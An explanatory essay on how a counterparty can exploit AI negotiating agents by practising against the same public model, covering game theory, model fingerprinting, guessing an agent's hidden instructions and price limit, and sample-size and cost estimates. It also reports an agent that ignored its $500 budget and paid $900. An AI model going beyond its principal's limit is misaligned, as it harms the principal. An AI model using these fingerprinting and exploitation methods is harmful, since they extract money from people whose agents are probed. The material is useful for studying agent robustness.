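# Exploiting AI Negotiators by Testing Against the Same Public Model

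## Buying and selling through agents that share a model

An AI negotiating agent is software that bargains over price and terms for a person or a firm. Many of these agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Most firms that use an agent rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of training their own, and anyone else can rent the same model. A supplier who expects to face a purchasing agent can therefore build an imitation of it, bargain with the imitation thousands of times in private, and bring the tactics that worked best to the real negotiation.

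An agent's principal is the person or firm it negotiates for. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, and is usually the one who practises against the shared model.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot buy anything on its own. A developer turns it into an agent by adding written instructions (whom it acts for, what to buy and how to behave), a private price limit, some memory of earlier exchanges, and tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model requests them. The software sends the model the instructions and the record of the negotiation so far, and the model returns a message for the other side or a request to use a tool. The software delivers the message or runs the tool, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. This repeats until one side accepts or walks away.

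*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. Each agent has five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. The customer's agent starts without knowing which business can fill the order or at what price, and the business's agent starts without knowing the customer's budget, so they have to find out by talking. The market accepts any software that sends valid requests, so an agent that runs on a language model may be trading with a simple script that follows fixed rules.

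When an agent's private limit is only a sentence in its instructions, nothing outside the model enforces it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of experiments by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent talked the seller down from about $1,000 and then closed the deal at $900.

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text to the model and receives a reply, and the customer pays according to the amount of text. A manufacturer's purchasing department and its supplier's sales office can both be customers. Both then get the same model, with the same tendencies from its training, such as how quickly it makes concessions and which arguments lead it to make them.

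Anyone can rent the shared model. The deployed agent is that model plus the private instructions, limit, tools and memory that one principal has given it. A counterparty can make a rented copy by calling the shared model through the API with its own guess at the instructions. The copy resembles the deployed agent only as far as that guess is accurate.

### A buyer at $100 and a seller at $60

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for an item that costs the seller $60. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each side would accept before walking away. (The seller's equals its cost because no other customer is waiting.) Both sides gain at any price between $60 and $100, which is called the bargaining range or zone of possible agreement. A deal at price p leaves the buyer better off by 100 − p and the seller by p − 60. These gains always add up to $40, the surplus, and the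 price determines how it is divided. At $80 each side gets $20, while at $95 the seller gets $35 and the buyer $5. A seller who learns how to handle the buyer's agent may get more of the surplus but does not increase it, and if the seller pushes so hard that the agent leaves, neither side gains anything.

Suppose the buyer's agent follows a crude rule. It opens at $50, waits for the seller's opening figure, and offers the midpoint if that is no more than $100. A seller who opens at $110 sells at $80, and one who opens at $130 sells at $90. The seller's opening figure acts as an anchor, a number that pulls the final price towards itself, and each extra dollar on it adds fifty cents to the price. The seller's best response, the strategy that earns the most against the buyer's particular strategy, is to open at $150, which makes the midpoint exactly $100 and gives the seller the whole surplus.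 The same opening would earn nothing against an agent with a different rule, such as breaking off whenever the seller opens above $120.

To choose the $150 opening price, the seller had to know both the agent's halfway rule and the buyer's $100 limit. A seller could discover the rule by practising on a copy of the model, but the copy wouldn't contain this buyer's limit. A seller who guesses that the limit is $105 and opens at $160 loses the sale. Real models also follow such rules less consistently. They can answer the same message differently on different occasions, so a seller would practise thousands of times rather than five to detect a tendency.

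### Where such agents are in use

Supplier negotiation is the use closest to the example. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while the companies using them are still working out how much authority to give them. A Chinese-language report by 鲍, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, covers an interview with the venture-capital firm a16z by Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents to large companies. Keil says large companies used to lack the staff to haggle over purchases under $50,000, so a supplier could send a bill for $40,000 and expect no argument. Lio's agents now haggle over these orders. At first, a person approves each move the agent proposes. As trust grows, customers let the agent act alone on purchases of tens of thousands of dollars,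 and sometimes hundreds of thousands. Human specialists stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions.

Keil also argues that even a mediocre negotiating agent carries almost no risk on small orders, because the alternative was no negotiation. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it holds only if suppliers keep quoting the same prices as before. A supplier who has learned what discount the agent usually settles for can add that amount to the quote before negotiating.

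Shopping assistants get more attention, but they mostly do not bargain. They find a product, fill the cart and pay the posted price, so a seller who wants to exploit one has to influence what the agent reads more than what it offers. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), the most detailed recent count, covers orders that agents themselves placed with merchants in the network of Forter, a fraud-prevention company. In the week to 29 November 2026, Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September, placed 53% of these orders, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, such orders were at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season and averaged $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly.

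The multiple is so large because the base was close to zero. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, two thousand times as much. At Forter's average order value, $20 million is about 90,000 purchases. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites was 91% above the previous year, but traffic is a looser measure than orders, since a person may click through from a chatbot and then buy without its help. People are certainly interested in agents. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up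 a Muse agent by late October.

Retailers block many of those agents. Amazon blocked Muse within days of its launch, after asking Meta to exclude its site, and cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon is also trying to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) mentions a less public motive: Amazon earned $68 billion in a year from advertising, and an agent does not look at ads the way a person does. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other merchants, let Muse in, according to Goswami (2026) in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*.

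Yildirim writes that Kohl's and Tapestry, the owner of Coach, do not let agents complete purchases, and that Delta Air Lines does not let them buy tickets. Chewy and Neiman Marcus block some agents. The RealReal, a second-hand luxury site, tightened its defences in October after reporters used Muse to keep items on hold for hours through a feature meant to reserve them for 20 minutes. Williams-Sonoma has the strictest written terms of these companies. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that its new terms forbid customers to let any agent buy for them without the company's written permission, and require every automated tool on its sites to identify itself.

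That last demand, which Amazon also makes, affects whether sellers can benefit from practising in advance. Muse and Grok use a shop's ordinary web pages much as a person would, and 80% of the agent orders Forter counted in the last week of November were placed this way. A seller who cannot tell which agent is visiting cannot choose the tactic that works on it. An agent has good reasons to identify itself, but doing so also reveals which model the seller should practise against.

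### Skill, learning at the table, and practice in advance

An agent can do badly in a negotiation for several reasons, and people who discuss the risks of automated bargaining often run them together.

A party can do worse in a negotiation because the other side's agent reasons or argues better. In the experiments that Stanford HAI summarises, buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than buyers whose agent matched the seller's, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. A principal with the weaker agent can rent the stronger model.

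The counterparty can also learn during the negotiation, by watching how the agent responds to a first offer and adjusting the second. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a deliberate version for repeated negotiations. The system drafts several possible replies, simulates how the opponent might answer them over a number of turns, and then has an evaluation model read the negotiation history and pick the reply most likely to end well. Both this method and practice in advance rely on simulating the opponent, but they get their information from different sources. A system that learns during the negotiation improves its picture of the opponent from moves in real rounds. Those rounds are few, a bad experiment in one of them can lose the deal, and the principal on the other side has a record of everything that happened.

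A counterparty that practises in advance against the same model can fail ten thousand times with no deal at stake and no one watching, except possibly the developer that runs the API. It can then use its prepared tactic from the first message of the real negotiation. It doesn't need a better model than its victim has. In the $100/$60 example, a salesperson told to open at $150 does as well as any machine. Renting the strongest model on the market doesn't guarantee the principal protection, because the counterparty can rent that model too.

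The three advantages mix in real negotiations, which affects what counts as evidence. If a large model beats a small one, that is evidence about skill but not about practice. To isolate practice, an experimenter would put the same model on both sides, fix one side's tactic before the first message, and compare its earnings with those of an identical agent that had never practiced against the copy. Few negotiation experiments have that form, so much of the evidence on how much practice helps has to come from studies designed to measure something else.

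### From a copy to a tactic that works on many buyers

Practising against a copy of an agent helps a counterparty only if four steps succeed in order. The counterparty must first make a close enough copy by finding out or guessing which model the agent runs on and roughly what its instructions contain. It must then run the copy through many negotiations and record what it accepts, when it concedes and what sways it. Such tests do reveal weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues, for example, found that every model they tried strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Next, the counterparty must search for the opening figure, argument or timing that earns the most against the copy. Finally, it must use the result against other people's real agents, many of which may run on the same few models.

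Each step can fail. The guessed instructions may omit a line telling the real agent to ignore opening demands. A weakness may be real but too small to be worth a search, or the search may find a quirk of the copy that the deployed agent lacks. The developer may also replace the model before the tactic has earned back what it cost to find.

The seller profits almost entirely by reusing what they learn in practice. If practice raises the price in the example from $80 to $85, the seller gains $5 on a single sale, which would hardly pay for an afternoon's work. A seller who meets ten thousand such buyers gains $50,000 from the same afternoon, and each buyer loses too little to notice.

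## What a bargainer gains from being able to simulate the other side

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to analyze how much a seller can gain on each sale by studying an agent in advance. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation that could arise. A pure strategy fixes one action for each situation, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the possible actions. An agent that runs on a language model usually follows a mixed strategy, since it can answer the same offer in different ways.

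### Best responses and exploitability

Let S(s, b) be the seller's average profit when the seller uses strategy s and the buyer's agent uses strategy b. A best response to b is a strategy s* that maximizes S(s, b). Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the seller earns v in equilibrium, the exploitability of the agent's strategy is S(s*, b) − v, the extra profit the seller makes by tailoring its strategy to this agent.

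For example, in rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, the best response to a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is to play paper always. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns 25 cents a round on average. Equilibrium play earns nothing on average, so this player's exploitability is 25 cents. A player who chooses each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, even if the opponent has read its program.

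In larger games nobody can compute the best response exactly, but a program can often learn a good approximation. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, treat an opponent with a fixed strategy as part of the environment, so a program can learn to beat it by trial and error. They tested a trained agent in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. The agent lost 0.72 chips a game to a player close to equilibrium. An opponent trained specifically against it, which could consult the agent's strategy while planning, won about 2.2 chips a game, about three times as much.

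Rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a fixed average result, the value of the game, against any opponent. No opponent can exploit these equilibrium strategies, because an opponent could earn more than the value only by pushing the player below it.

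Haggling is zero-sum only if a sale is certain, because both sides lose their share of the $40 surplus if the talks fail. The only gain the buyer can guarantee against every possible seller is zero, the same as from walking away.

Bargaining also has no single equilibrium to aim for. Suppose each side writes down a final figure, and they trade at the seller's figure if the buyer's is at least as high. If both write $70, neither gains by changing their figure, and the same is true of $90 and every other price in the bargaining range. But if the buyer writes $70 and the seller writes $90, each is following an equilibrium strategy and they make no deal. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out more generally that players who choose equilibrium strategies can both finish below what each could have secured alone. Self-play doesn't solve this problem. *Guarantees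 for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives the example of DORA, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, which did well against copies of itself but badly against agents that played like people.

### The value of knowing the acceptance curve

A seller who quotes one final price needs to know only the agent's acceptance curve, which is the probability that the agent accepts at each price. Suppose, for illustration, the seller knows that the buyer's agent accepts $80 with probability 0.95, $90 with probability 0.85 and $98 with probability 0.60. The seller's expected profit is the price minus the $60 cost, multiplied by the probability of acceptance. The buyer's expected gain is $100 minus the price, multiplied by the same probability.

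| Price | Probability of acceptance | Seller's expected profit | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.95 | $19.00 | $19.00 | $38.00 |
| $90 | 0.85 | $25.50 | $8.50 | $34.00 |
| $98 | 0.60 | $22.80 | $1.20 | $24.00 |

Of the three prices, $90 is the best for the seller. Knowing the curve gains the seller an average of $6.50 per negotiation if they would otherwise have quoted the $80 midpoint. It gains them nothing if they would have guessed $90 anyway. In the first case the buyer loses an average of $10.50, more than the seller gains, because ten more negotiations in every hundred fail at the higher price, and each failure loses the $40 the two sides would have shared.

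The seller needs only a rough estimate of the agent's behavior to do better than the $80 midpoint. Quoting $90 beats quoting $80 as long as the true probability that the agent accepts $90 is above 0.63, so a copy that overstates this probability by 20 percentage points still leads the seller to a better price. Choosing between $90 and $98 takes a more accurate estimate, because $98 would be the better quote if the agent accepted it with probability 0.68 instead of 0.60.

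An agent's exploitability depends on which equilibrium one compares with, so the $6.50 does not measure it. If the two sides always trade at $80 in equilibrium, the seller earns $20 there, and the $25.50 earned against this agent is $5.50 more. If they always trade at $95, the seller earns $35 in equilibrium and $9.50 less against this agent. In bargaining, it is clearer to state the seller's gain over a named alternative, such as the midpoint.

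### When one side can pay to look

The buyer in this example does not respond to the seller's knowledge. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes the case where both sides know that one of them may simulate the other before acting. It adds an extra move to an ordinary two-player game. One player can pay a cost c to learn exactly which action the other has chosen, and then play the best response to it. The other player cannot tell whether this has happened.

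The main example is about trust. Alice could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If Bobble has told the assistant to cooperate, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has told it to defect, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble takes $150,000. If Alice walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect if it were sure she would trust it.

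Now let Alice pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant. She can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would rather save the fee. She can't always trust blindly either, because Bobble would then defect. She must therefore mix the two, which she will do only if they pay the same. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects, and count in thousands of dollars:

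- Blind trust earns Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d, which is 25 − 125d.
- Simulation earns her 25(1 − d) − 7, which is 18 − 25d, since she walks out whenever she sees a defection coming.

Alice does equally well by trusting blindly and by simulating when d is 7%. Bobble must also be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. It earns $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By defecting, it earns $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Its expected earnings are therefore equal when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, where both had nothing before. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

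Lowering the simulation fee changes how often Bobble defects, but doesn't lead Alice to simulate more. At a fee of $2,000, Bobble defects 2% of the time. Alice simulates five times in six, a rate that depends on Bobble's payoffs, which the fee doesn't affect. Above $20,000, the fee cancels Alice's whole gain and she stops simulating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, apart from some cases with tied payoffs, cheap enough simulation allows both players to do better in any game where the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the simulated player.

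In a zero-sum game, by contrast, simulation can help only the player who does it. In other games, it can hurt both players. In another of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them would then lock the profits behind a password. The other would never risk guessing the password but could learn it by simulating the partner who set it. That partner foresees the theft and refuses the project, so neither earns the 100.

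Price bargaining resembles the last two cases more than the trust game. Once a sale is certain, the buyer loses whatever the seller gains from knowing how the buyer's agent concedes. A firm that expects suppliers to learn its limits from its agent may also keep the agent out of deals both sides would have liked, as the partner with the password did. Simulation could still help both sides where it saves a sale, for instance by showing a seller that a planned quote of $120 would end the talks.

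The model also gives the simulated side more foresight than many real principals have. Bobble keeps its defections down to 7% because it expects Alice to look. A firm that rents a language model and writes a page of instructions has usually not chosen its agent's concessions with a simulating supplier in mind. And the model assumes that simulation is perfect and available to one side only. (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, treat programs that simulate each other.)

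### Agents that randomise

A perfect simulation would predict even the agent's random choices. A rented copy of the agent's language model can show how often the agent accepts $90, but not whether it will accept today. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg et al., 2025) analyses this weaker form of simulation, in which the simulating player learns only the other player's mixed strategy.

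In the example, assume that an agent willing to pay $98 on a given day would also pay any lower price. It will then pay up to $98 on 60% of days, up to $90 on another 25%, and up to $80 on another 10%, and will accept none of these prices on the remaining 5%. A seller who could foresee each day's outcome would charge the highest of these prices the agent would accept and earn an average of 0.60 × $38 + 0.25 × $30 + 0.10 × $20, or $32.30, per negotiation. A seller who knows only the probabilities earns $25.50. Unpredictable randomness therefore prevents the seller from gaining $6.80 of the $13.30 that perfect foresight would add to the midpoint profit. The seller can still gain the other $6.50 by knowing the probabilities.

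Randomness also removes the benefit of simulation in the trust game. In the 2025 version, Bob sends a robot to act for him. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each earn $20,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob earns $100,000. Simulation costs $2,000. Bob has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, because if it cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will see this and still trust it.

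The same reasoning lets Bob choose a robot that cooperates less often. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, the money is gone either way, so she will trust any robot that leaves her an expected gain, meaning one that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. But a robot at that threshold earns her nothing to cover the $2,000 cost, so she doesn't simulate in the first place. The players are then back in the original game, where Alice walks out.

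Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation becomes useful again when Alice has a cautious alternative. Suppose she can partially trust the robot, so that she and Bob each gain $10,000 if it cooperates and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. Bob now has to keep the robot cooperating about 88% of the time, because below that Alice switches from full to partial trust and he earns less. At 88%, full trust earns Alice almost $6,000, enough to cover the cost of the simulation. This weaker kind of simulation is also better than perfect simulation in the password example, because a randomly generated password stays secret.

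### When it pays to be predictable

So far the agent's predictability has mostly cost its principal money, but Thomas Schelling, the economist who founded the modern study of bargaining tactics, drew attention to cases where it helps. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note on where the idea came from, he quotes his own formulation: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a seller can see that a buyer cannot pay more than $75, the seller's best response is to quote $75 rather than lose the sale. The seller then makes a profit of $15, and the buyer gains $25, compared with $20 under an even split.

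Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy in full view, and the other, the follower, plays a best response. The leader's average payoff under the best possible commitment is the Stackelberg value. It is often higher than the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium and never lower, because the leader could always commit to the equilibrium strategy.

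A seller's ability to simulate can therefore work in the buyer's favour. The 2023 paper on simulation games describes a game where the player who can simulate earns 2 in the ordinary equilibrium. Free simulation adds another equilibrium, in which the other player commits to a tougher action, confident that the simulator will see it and give way, and the simulator earns only 1. Similarly, if suppliers are going to test a purchasing department's agent anyway, the department could give them one that never pays more than $75. The suppliers will trust their own tests more than any statement the department could make.

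The buyer's result depends on how the seller expects it to behave. Compared with the midpoint, a buyer known to refuse any price above $75 gains $5, while one known to yield, as in the acceptance curve above, loses $10.50. Language models often tend to yield by default, and someone has to add a firm limit. If the $75 ceiling is only in the buyer's private instructions, the supplier's copy of the model lacks it. The supplier then quotes $90 based on the copy's acceptance curve, and the sale falls through because the buyer won't go above $75.

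The agent also has to keep to its ceiling. In experiments summarised by Stanford HAI, an agent with a $500 budget paid $900 for an iPhone. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies unreliable commitments, where nobody knows in advance whether a player will stay committed or be free to compromise. As both sides' commitments weaken towards nothing, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing a surplus, which gives an even split when the two sides are equally strong.

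If the seller can make only one quote, asking $100 earns $40 if the agent accepts, while asking $75 earns a sure $15. The ceiling therefore deters the higher quote if it holds in more than five runs out of eight. But if the seller can try $100 first and return to $75 after a refusal, the seller loses nothing by trying and earns more in every run in which the agent accepts the higher price.

A firm ceiling can also lose the buyer good deals. If the item costs some sellers $80, a buyer with a $75 ceiling buys nothing from them, although both sides would have gained at a price of $90. Compared with always splitting the difference, the ceiling gains the buyer $5 from each $60 seller and loses $10 from each $80 seller. The buyer comes out ahead only if more than two thirds of sellers are $60 sellers.

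### Whether learning from experience protects an agent

An agent with a memory might learn from bad deals to concede less. Computer scientists judge such learning by regret. After T rounds, regret is the total the learner would have earned by playing its single best action in every round, minus the total it actually earned. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

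*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that an opponent who knows the algorithm can still gain a good deal despite that guarantee. Many common algorithms are mean-based, meaning they almost always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. In the paper's main example, adapted here to dollars and 600 rounds, the item is worth $25 to the buyer in half the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter. The buyer decides whether to bid before learning the price. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $15,000.

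Instead the seller gives the item away for 300 rounds and then charges $100. The algorithm keeps a separate running total of its gains from bidding at each of the three values. When the item is worth $50, the algorithm gains $50 each time during the free period and loses $50 each time afterward, so the total stays positive until the end and the algorithm keeps buying. When the item is worth $25, the total reaches zero at round 400 and the algorithm stops buying. The seller earns $20,000 in all: $10,000 in rounds 301 to 400, when the algorithm buys every time, and $10,000 in the last 200 rounds, when it buys half the time. A more elaborate schedule takes nearly the item's whole value of $30,000.

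A negotiating agent normally sees the price before it accepts, so it would not pay $100 for something worth $25. Braverman and colleagues also consider a buyer that never bids above the item's value. For the first 200 rounds the seller accepts only bids of $50, and after that it accepts $25 as well. When the item is worth $100, the algorithm keeps bidding $50 to the end because that bid has the larger cumulative payoff. The seller earns $17,500, which is a smaller gain but still about 17% more than it would earn with the fixed price.

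*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question from auctions to games in general. It uses the game below, where the first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff, the second is the learner's, and ε is small and positive.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent: Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

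The opponent earns 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle. The Stackelberg value is 0. Over 1,000 rounds against a mean-based learner, the opponent can do far better by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, while Middle's total falls to −500. After the switch, Left's total soon drops below 0. Middle now earns 1 a round but needs the whole second half to return to 0, so the learner plays Right, whose total is 0. The opponent earns 2 a round for nearly 500 rounds, or about 1 a round over the whole game.

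The learner is vulnerable because it judges Middle by old evidence. Learners that meet a stricter standard, no swap regret, avoid this weakness. A learner has no swap regret if it could not have done noticeably better by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. As Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, such a learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played Right, and that record quickly shows that Middle would have been better. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin against a learner with no swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that against any learner without this property, an opponent can do so in some game. Simpler fixes work in particular markets. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*,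 Zhao (2026) shows how to make any no-regret bidding algorithm robust in single-item auctions by changing how it represents its bids.

Even the best of these learners is poorly protected against an opponent who refuses to budge. Deng and colleagues also prove that an opponent can get nearly the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner by playing the Stackelberg strategy in every round. In haggling, that value can be almost the entire surplus. If a seller knows the agent's limit is $100 and insists on $99 in every deal, the agent can gain only $1 or nothing, and a no-regret learner learns to accept the $1.

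Purchasing agents also have budgets, which make learning harder because an agent can't know whether to spend now or save for later. As a result, no algorithm can guarantee a learner with a budget low regret against every opponent. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) nevertheless presents an algorithm that limits any opponent to roughly its Stackelberg value, adjusted for budgets. The algorithm has to randomise, because an opponent who can simulate a learner without randomness wins every round of matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

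All these results concern algorithms that meet the same opponent over many rounds. An agent that remembers deals with dozens of suppliers is harder to steer, since each supplier sees only its own part of that history. An agent that runs on a rented model and starts every deal with an empty memory does not learn from one deal to the next. Its acceptance curve stays the same, so the seller can collect the $6.50 repeatedly until the principal changes the instructions or the developer replaces the model.

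## From API access to a working copy of the other side's agent

No buyer publishes its agent's acceptance curve, so a seller has to estimate it by testing a copy built on the same public model through an API, then check the estimate against real deals.

### Recognising the model

Vendors sometimes advertise which model their agent uses. When a vendor doesn't, asking the agent rarely gives a reliable answer. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each what they were. Only 8% of the answers named the exact model, and one DeepSeek model gave its name as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini every time.

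An agent's answers to other questions reveal more about which model it runs on. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) sent eight fixed questions to an application and trained a classifier to recognise the underlying model from the replies. The best questions get replies that differ between models but stay similar for the same model, whatever instructions the application adds. The classifier identified the correct model out of 42 over 95% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues point out that someone who has identified the model can then experiment through the developer's API instead of on the application, which may limit or detect their queries.

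Adapted models are harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied LLMmap to 22 suspect models to find each one's parent model. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five.

A salesperson can also identify the model without asking odd questions. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) did so with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. Their conversations covered 70 topics, including negotiation, but the classifier had only six models to choose from.

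Shopping agents often click through a website without any conversation. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) uses the term "blind fingerprinting" for cases like this, where the observer sees only the effects of what the model does. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and pauses of agents running on 14 models while they used Amazon and Wikipedia. Their classifier identified the models with an F1 score of up to 96%, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. It needed a fairly long visit, with an average score of 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after a hundred.

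The classifier's accuracy also depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a coding agent service has secretly swapped the model its customers are paying for. With separate reference data for each harness, the method identified the right model in 91% to 99% of cases. When models outside the reference set could also appear, its average success rate on known and unknown models was about 80%.

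Yan and colleagues got the best results by asking visiting agents multiple-choice questions of taste, such as which colour to pick. With ten answers, they could identify which of 25 models an agent used with 99.0% accuracy. They then tested seven models in four widely used agent programs and reached 99.7% accuracy with 30 answers. Preparing the questions cost an estimated $485, and adding a new model costs between $4.50 and $17. A seller who meets the same agents repeatedly can therefore expect to learn which model they use, unless the principal has adapted the model or chosen an obscure one.

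### Guessing the instructions and the limit

The seller next writes plausible instructions for the buyer's agent, covering whom it buys for, how hard it should bargain, and what it must not reveal. Recovering the exact text from conversation is difficult. When White and colleagues used a classifier to choose among many possible sets of instructions, they could get accuracy little above 63%. But the exact wording may not matter much. Their classifiers could tell a two-sentence summary of the instructions from the original nearly 99% of the time, but a paraphrase less than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results concern how agents write, and an agent's concessions could be more or less sensitive to wording.

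A cautious seller would therefore write ten plausible versions and compare the results. If the copy accepts $90 between 82% and 88% of the time under all ten, the missing details probably don't matter much. If the rate ranges from 40% to 95%, the seller can't use the copy to predict whether the real agent will accept $90.

The buyer's reservation price needs more care. Suppose the seller thinks it is equally likely to be $85 or $100, and runs the copy with each limit. With the $100 limit, the copy accepts $80 with probability 0.95 and $90 with probability 0.85, as in the earlier acceptance-curve example. With the $85 limit, suppose it accepts $80 with probability 0.70 and never accepts $90. The seller can average the two curves:

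- A quote of $80 succeeds with probability (0.95 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.825 and earns $16.50 on average.
- A quote of $90 succeeds with probability (0.85 + 0) / 2 = 0.425 and earns $12.75.

A seller who assumed the limit was $100 would quote $90 and earn $3.75 less per negotiation than one who allowed for both limits. In general, if w(L) is the probability that the limit is L, and A(p | L) is the copy's acceptance rate at price p with that limit, the averaged curve is A(p) = Σ w(L) A(p | L). The seller must average the acceptance rates rather than the limits, because a single copy with a limit of $92.50 might often accept $90, which half of the real buyers cannot pay.

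In this example, $90 becomes the better quote once the probability of the $100 limit exceeds about 68%. The agent's opening offer alone may raise the probability above that threshold. Suppose the copy opens at $70 or more in 60% of runs with the $100 limit, but in only 20% of runs with the $85 limit. If the real agent opens at $70 or more, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the $100 limit from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, so the seller should quote $90.

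### How many runs the seller needs

Each run at a given price ends in acceptance or refusal. If the copy accepts in a fraction p of n independent runs, the standard error, which measures the typical error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 runs and an acceptance rate of 0.85, it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 0.018, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.815 to 0.885 for the copy's acceptance rate. With five runs and the same acceptance rate, the standard error would be about 0.16, too large to be useful. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

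Running the model 400 times at each price is usually enough to choose a quote. With the $100 limit, quoting $90 earns $2.70 more on average than quoting $98, and the standard error of that difference is about $1.07, so the seller would pick the better of the two prices about 99 times in 100.

If the two sides haggle, the seller also needs the concession path, which is the agent's average offer at each turn. A simple average can mislead because it leaves out runs that have already ended. If half of the runs end in a deal by turn five, the average offer at turn eight comes only from runs in which the agent held out longer. It is safer to fix a complete script for the seller's side, run it 400 times, and compare its average profit with that of other scripts, counting every failed negotiation as zero. Each negotiation counts as one observation, however many turns it has, because each reply depends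 on earlier messages.

### What 10,000 negotiations cost

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each side sends ten messages of 100 tokens, and the seller's messages come from a script that costs nothing to run. One negotiation then uses 20,000 input tokens, because every call includes the instructions and the conversation so far. Current models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers bill this as output. At 500 output tokens per reply, including reasoning, one negotiation uses 5,000 output tokens. Ten thousand negotiations use 200 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens.

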